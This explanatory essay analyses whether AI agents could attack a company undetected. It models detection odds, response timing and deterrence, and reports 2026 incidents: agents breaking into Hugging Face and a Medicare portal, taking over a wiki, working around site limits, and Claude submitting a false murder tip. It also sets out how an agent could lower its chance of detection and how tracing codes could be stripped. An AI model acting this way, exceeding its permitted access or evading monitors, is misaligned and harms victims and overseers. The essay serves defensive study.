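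Fast thinking helps an AI exploit a lapse in a company's defences, though it can't make the lapse come sooner. If the lapse lasts only 20 minutes, an AI that is already watching can act in time, while a human thief may well be asleep. Waiting also costs software little, because it has no living expenses. A company with rare, brief lapses may therefore be fairly safe from people but much less safe from an AI that can wait for them.

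While an agent waits, its knowledge of the company goes out of date, the company may fix the flaw the agent meant to use, and somebody may notice the agent. Waiting helps the agent only when openings appear faster than these things happen.

### What would settle the point

The two sides disagree mainly about n, the number of trials an attacker has to make on the target. Researchers could measure n at companies that volunteered. Several generations of AI, given the same access and information, would try to get a harmless test payment past officers they had never dealt with. Some would first practise on simulations, some on officers at other companies, and some not at all. The researchers would count the live attempts each AI needed and the days those attempts took.

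If the number of attempts an AI needed to get past this officer fell towards one with each generation, even without practice, better thinking would be replacing trial and error. If the number fell only for AIs that had practised on other officers, trials would still be necessary, but the attacker could make most of them where this officer would never see them. If every generation needed about as many attempts on her as the one before, the sceptics would be right.

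A slower test of this question is already under way in medicine. Levitt says he wouldn't be surprised if computers could predict the results of final-stage drug trials within five years. If they can, the sceptics will lose one of their best examples of something people can learn only by waiting.

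## Whether an AI can act long enough without being noticed

Every attempt on the finance officer's company gives somebody a chance to notice it. Even a plan that works first time usually has many steps, and each step may leave a trace. If the chance that somebody notices any one step is d, and the steps are independent, a plan of n steps stays unseen with probability

(1 − d)^n

If an AI takes 50 steps, each with an independent 2 per cent chance of being noticed, it has a 36 per cent chance of finishing unnoticed. Cutting the chance of being noticed at each step to 0.5 per cent raises that to 78 per cent. An AI that can't hide its steps any better can also reach 78 per cent by finding a route that takes only 12 steps.

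Steps are rarely independent, though, and assuming they are can make the estimate too high or too low. One alert makes people more watchful. Suppose a clerk sees a strange login halfway through the 50 steps and mentions it to her colleagues, who then notice each later step 20 per cent of the time instead of 2. The chance that they miss all of the remaining 25 steps falls from 60 per cent to 0.4 per cent.

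A blind spot has the opposite effect, because an agent can take any number of steps there unnoticed. Suppose half of all companies never look at the records of the software the agent uses, while the other half have a 4 per cent chance of noticing each step. The average chance of noticing a step is still 2 per cent, but the agent's chance of getting through 50 steps unseen is now 56 per cent.

In 2026, OpenAI's agents took over a little-used wiki where they could go unnoticed. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that outside researchers found roughly 17,000 posts on the wiki, a German site for software developers that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. On a busy site, somebody would probably have complained within the hour. OpenAI employees had known about the agents for weeks, according to a Reuters report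 cited by Nolan (2026) in Fortune, but the company confirmed the episode only after Reuters published its story.

### Noticing in time

Detection protects the payment only if

time to notice + time to respond < time to finish

where the first and last times run from the start of the attempt. Attackers often work slowly to avoid looking suspicious, as Lohn observed, but working slowly also gives the defenders longer to respond. Which is better for the attacker depends on how quickly they do so. The next table gives the chance of success for two versions of the 50-step plan, if any alert that leaves enough time for a response stops it.

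| Plan | Response takes a day | Response takes a minute |
|---|---|---|
| One hour in all, 2 per cent chance of notice at each step | 100% | 37% |
| Ten weeks in all, 0.5 per cent chance of notice at each step | 78% | 78% |

An agent should act quickly, without trying to avoid notice, if the company reads its alerts the next morning, but slowly if the company's bank automatically freezes suspicious payments.

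Real agents can move fast. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents that attacked Hugging Face first ran commands on its servers on 11 July. By the next day they had administrator-level access, or something close to it, across several groups of servers. A security team that took two days to respond could not have prevented that.

A company can also meet the condition by making the attack take longer, for instance by holding payments to new payees for two days. This helps only if somebody looks at the payment during that time.

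### Seeing an effect without seeing an attack

People can notice an effect, such as missing money, without realising that somebody attacked them. They can also recognise an attack without knowing that an AI carried it out, or know that an AI did it without knowing whose it was, as Hugging Face did.

Events inside OpenAI before the Hugging Face attack show that people can see the effects of AI agents' activity for weeks without understanding them. On 12 May an agent in training left a note for other agents on an internal service for sharing software, and the service became an unauthorised message board. In late May one team saw some of this activity, along with internet access that the agents were not supposed to have. On 4 July the agents' heavy use crashed the service. Security staff opened an incident the next day, removed exposed credentials and rebuilt the service, which wiped the message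 board. But the people leading that response did not know about the board or understand what it meant, and by 8 July the agents had built another. An alert on 19 July led investigators to the agents' activity, more than nine weeks after the first note.

So OpenAI had noticed effects twice without recognising their cause. This counts against applying the formula as if one sighting were enough to expose a plan. If staff understand only one sighting in four, the effective value of d falls from 2 per cent to 0.5 per cent, and the agent's chance of avoiding exposure over 50 steps rises back to 78 per cent.

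### A false tip in Philadelphia

On the night of 18 July, in an automated test at Anthropic, Claude Haiku 4.5 made up example tasks for randomly chosen web pages and then carried them out. One page belonged to a site where the Philadelphia police collect tips about unsolved murders. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* reports that Claude filled in the form and claimed to remember somebody near the scene who matched the description, although the page described no suspect. It left the optional name and contact fields blank. Its instructions forbade logging in or giving personal information, but not submitting forms.

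Anthropic discovered Claude's false tip on 28 September, 72 days after it was submitted, and told the police on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"*. The police had not known about the tip until then. The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia crime website* (2026) reports that they then found it in the site's records, marked as spam. It had never reached an investigator. The department called the delay unacceptable.

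The spam filter prevented any harm, but it is unclear whether it would do so again, because officials did not explain why the tip went to spam, according to The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*. If it was filtered because the contact fields were blank, a tip with an invented name and telephone number might have got through. The police also did not learn from the filter that an AI had written to them.

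Anthropic found the false tip, which had gone to a spam folder, by reviewing transcripts of its own evaluations. Engadget's *Anthropic says its AI agents tried to break into government websites* reports that the review began in July, after OpenAI admitted that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. Without that attack, Anthropic might not have found the tip.

The tip was one of several cases that Anthropic published on 9 October. In others, Claude models exploited a flaw in a university's server to run calculations on it, submitted real government forms, and accessed public data that an agency charges for. Anthropic calls most of this "persistence", meaning that Claude worked around a restriction when it could not finish a task. It considers the harm minimal. It has cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it is confident that its monitoring reliably catches such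 behaviour. Its new safeguards blocked every reported case in a test, but Anthropic built them knowing about those cases, so the test is little evidence that they would block new kinds of misbehaviour.

### An agent in the Medicare portal

In the Australian case, OpenAI had asked an agent to research public spending on medicine as part of an internal test. The agent tried to get non-public data from one government body and failed. Early on 19 June, Australian time, it broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, and took both public and non-public files. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said the agent had met blocks and found a way around them. The finance officer faces a similar risk, although nobody in the Australian case had intended to steal from Medicare.

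Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses emails and text messages that the government released to parliament to reconstruct what followed. OpenAI had recorded the incident internally by 12 August, after reviewing billions of test and training runs. It told the government on 10 September, 83 days after the breach. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took 'way too long'* reports that OpenAI attributed the gap between discovery and notification to validating and investigating the facts.

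The government then added to the delay. OpenAI had emailed a public mailbox for security tips, and staff at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, didn't see the email for almost 36 hours. They confirmed the flaw on 15 September, and the prime minister's office heard of the incident nine days after the email arrived. The email was about an old breach, which is less urgent than a current one, so this isn't a fair measure of how fast the agency could act in an emergency. Still, a thief who needed only a weekend would have had time to finish even if OpenAI had sent its email on the day he started. Albanese also wanted investigators to find out why the government's own systems had missed the breach, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

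The damage was small because the portal was separate from Medicare's main systems and held aggregate statistics, and because the agent was only looking for figures for its research. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records. Detection did not limit the harm, since the agent had finished long before anyone noticed.

Services Australia and the Philadelphia police each waited about twelve weeks to learn what an AI had done to them. Hugging Face caught the attack on its systems itself, within ten days, and disclosed it on 16 July, four days before OpenAI made the connection. According to people familiar with the investigation, cited in iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*, OpenAI noticed its agents' attack only after Hugging Face had contained it and alerted the FBI. A victim who watches her own systems can evidently learn of an attack much sooner than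 one who waits for the AI's developer to tell her.

### Tracing an agent to its owner

Even a watchful victim may not find out who sent an agent. Chocron and colleagues explain that the evidence is split between the victim and the vendor, the company that hosts the AI model. The victim sees what the agent did but not the account behind it. The vendor has records of the account and of the model's inputs and outputs, but doesn't see what the agent did in the outside world. With enough time and legal authority, investigators can already combine this evidence in a single case, but they could not do so for thousands of cases at once.

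Chocron and colleagues propose a shortcut. An authorised body, such as a police force or a platform's abuse team, places distinctive content where the agent will read it, such as an unusual reference code in a customer support reply. The vendor then searches its records from that short period for the code and finds the account. This worked almost perfectly in tests on agents whose operators were not trying to evade it.

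A criminal could remove the code by having software reword every message before the model sees it. To counter this, the researchers use a distinctive combination of meanings, such as a certain subject discussed in a certain tone on a telephone call. The agent needs that content to carry on the conversation, so removing it also makes the agent worse at its work. The researchers report that the method withstood the evasion attempts they tested.

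It would help the finance officer only under certain conditions:

- The agent has to be still reading. Once it has moved the money and stopped, nobody can send it a code, although a company could put marked content in its payment files beforehand.
- A vendor has to host the model, keep records and cooperate. The method does not cover a model that runs on the criminal's own computers.
- The account has to belong to the culprit. Anthropic (2026), in its September threat report, describes an attacker who used stolen API keys, the codes that let software use somebody's account. A trace could then lead to another victim.

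Anthropic says the sophistication of an attack no longer reliably shows who is responsible, because AI gives individuals skills that investigators used to take as a sign of a well-funded group, often a state.

Someone also has to ask for the trace, and the Philadelphia police had no reason to ask any AI company about a piece of spam.

### What the known cases leave out

Claude wasn't hiding during the 72 days in Philadelphia, so that figure doesn't show how long an AI can stay hidden. Anthropic thinks Claude was producing example content and did not mean to deceive anyone. The agents on the German wiki posted in public. An agent that tried to hide might go unnoticed for much longer than these did, or its precautions might draw attention that an ordinary form never would.

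A few agents have used disguises. In *OpenAI, Anthropic AI agents implicated in new breaches*, Cai reports that one agent created false online identities during tests by the UK's AI Security Institute. The institute caught it, so this agent also failed to stay hidden.

The more serious problem is that nobody can list the unnoticed attempts, and Anthropic's experience suggests that there are some. On 23 July Anthropic began to review transcripts of its cybersecurity tests, and it found three incidents in which Claude had broken into real organisations' systems, the earliest from April. In August it came across a set of transcripts it had overlooked and found a fourth incident, from January. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. Anthropic missed the January incident at first even though it had complete records of Claude's behaviour and good reason to look, and nobody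 holds such records for a criminal who runs a model at home.

The public record also depends on who chooses to publish. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* includes 24 incidents from public sources. Anthropic's reports on its models account for 21 of them, and a single OpenAI blog post accounts for the other three. These counts don't measure how often each company's agents misbehave, and a company's absence from the list doesn't mean its agents never do.

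Outside reviewers are not very confident in the monitoring either. In October 2026 METR reviewed Anthropic's risk report and agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's models was probably low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. In December the UK AI Security Institute reported that AI systems are becoming harder to monitor.

### Whether getting caught deters an AI

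An employee who steals from her company could lose her job, reputation and freedom. Most people never test whether they could get away with it. If the risk of being caught deterred AIs in the same way, a modest chance of detection would prevent far more attempts against the finance officer than were ever detected.

What an AI stands to lose depends on what it wants. If an agent cares only about getting one payment released, and its work ends when the task does, it has a reason to avoid an alarm that would stop the payment but no reason to worry about an investigation the following week. Punishment would not deter such an agent, so the company would have to rely on stopping it before the payment is released.

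An AI with longer-term aims could lose more by being caught than a human thief would. If one copy of a model is caught, the developer can withdraw every copy it controls, whereas courts don't imprison a whole gang because one member was caught. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI quarantined the weights of the model that was mainly responsible. A developer may also keep a model's past reasoning and search it again when better tools are available. An AI with longer-term aims therefore has to consider who might later read the records of what it does now. This might persuade it to behave, or to wait until it could act where nobody keeps records.

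The agents in the 2026 incidents don't seem to have weighed such risks carefully. One of those attacking Hugging Face reasoned that the attack was "arguably unauthorized" and "could be risky", but the attack continued. This shows that knowing about a rule was not enough to stop them. It is weaker evidence about whether expecting punishment would have stopped them, because the published excerpts don't show that they expected any.

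The threat of punishment also cannot deter an agent that believes it is doing what it was asked to do. Anthropic later questioned the early version of Claude Opus 4.6 that had carried out the January attack. SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models' 'biased reasoning'* reports that the model described its victim's machine as a target built for the exercise in 79 per cent of its answers, and as a real machine that was part of the exercise in the rest. It never said that the machine probably belonged to an outsider.

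The same agent had tried to leave its task eight times before the attack, but the test gave it no way to do so. OpenAI's agents rarely gave up either. The test that led to the Hugging Face attack had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks that the agents discussed on their message board. Giving the agents an acceptable way to report failure would probably have prevented more harm in these cases than threatening them. Threats can also backfire, because an agent that learns to fear getting caught may become better at hiding.

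Governments can more easily deter the people behind an agent. Ilia Kolochenko, a lawyer and security executive quoted by SC Media, says prosecutors must investigate once a victim files a criminal complaint, and that AI vendors who use such incidents for marketing are "playing with fire". Australia wants to hold developers responsible for what their agents do and toughen penalties, according to an ABC report relayed by The Insider's *Австралия ужесточает контроль над ИИ после взлома госпортала агентом OpenAI*. Government sources cited in the same report think OpenAI probably did not break existing law. US officials said in October that AI companies must now notify the people affected by such incidents, Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites*.

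These measures should make large companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic more careful, since they have money, reputations and known addresses. The measures would do much less to deter a criminal who runs an agent through a stolen account, because he weighs the risk of getting caught only if he thinks somebody can trace the attack to him.

### Counting the attempts that nobody notices

Researchers could plant attempts themselves to estimate how many go unnoticed. At companies that volunteered, AI agents would try to get harmless test payments released without anyone noticing, and staff would not know when this would happen. A referee would watch each attempt and stop any that threatened real harm. Staff would report anything suspicious, including when they saw it and what they thought had caused it.

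Suppose the researchers planted 100 attempts and the staff recognised 60 of them as attacks. If the staff also found 30 genuine attempts by AI agents in the same period, and these were as easy to recognise as the planted ones, there were probably about 50 genuine attempts in all (30 / 0.6), and the staff missed about 20. Real attackers might hide better than the planted agents, so the researchers should plant agents from several generations of AI and give some of those agents plenty of time to plan.

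To study deterrence, they could warn some of the agents that getting caught would end all their later work, and offer others an easy way to abandon the task. The agents would have to believe the warning and the offer, which may be hard to arrange if they suspect a test. If the warned agents made fewer attempts, fear of detection would be protecting the officer. If they made just as many but the staff recognised fewer of them, the warnings would be making her less safe.

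The timing of detection would matter as much as the number of agents caught. If staff kept catching most agents before the money left, even as the agents became more capable, sceptics would be right to treat detection as a strong limit. But if staff recognised most attacks only after the money had gone, the company would gain more from a two-day hold on payments than from another alarm.
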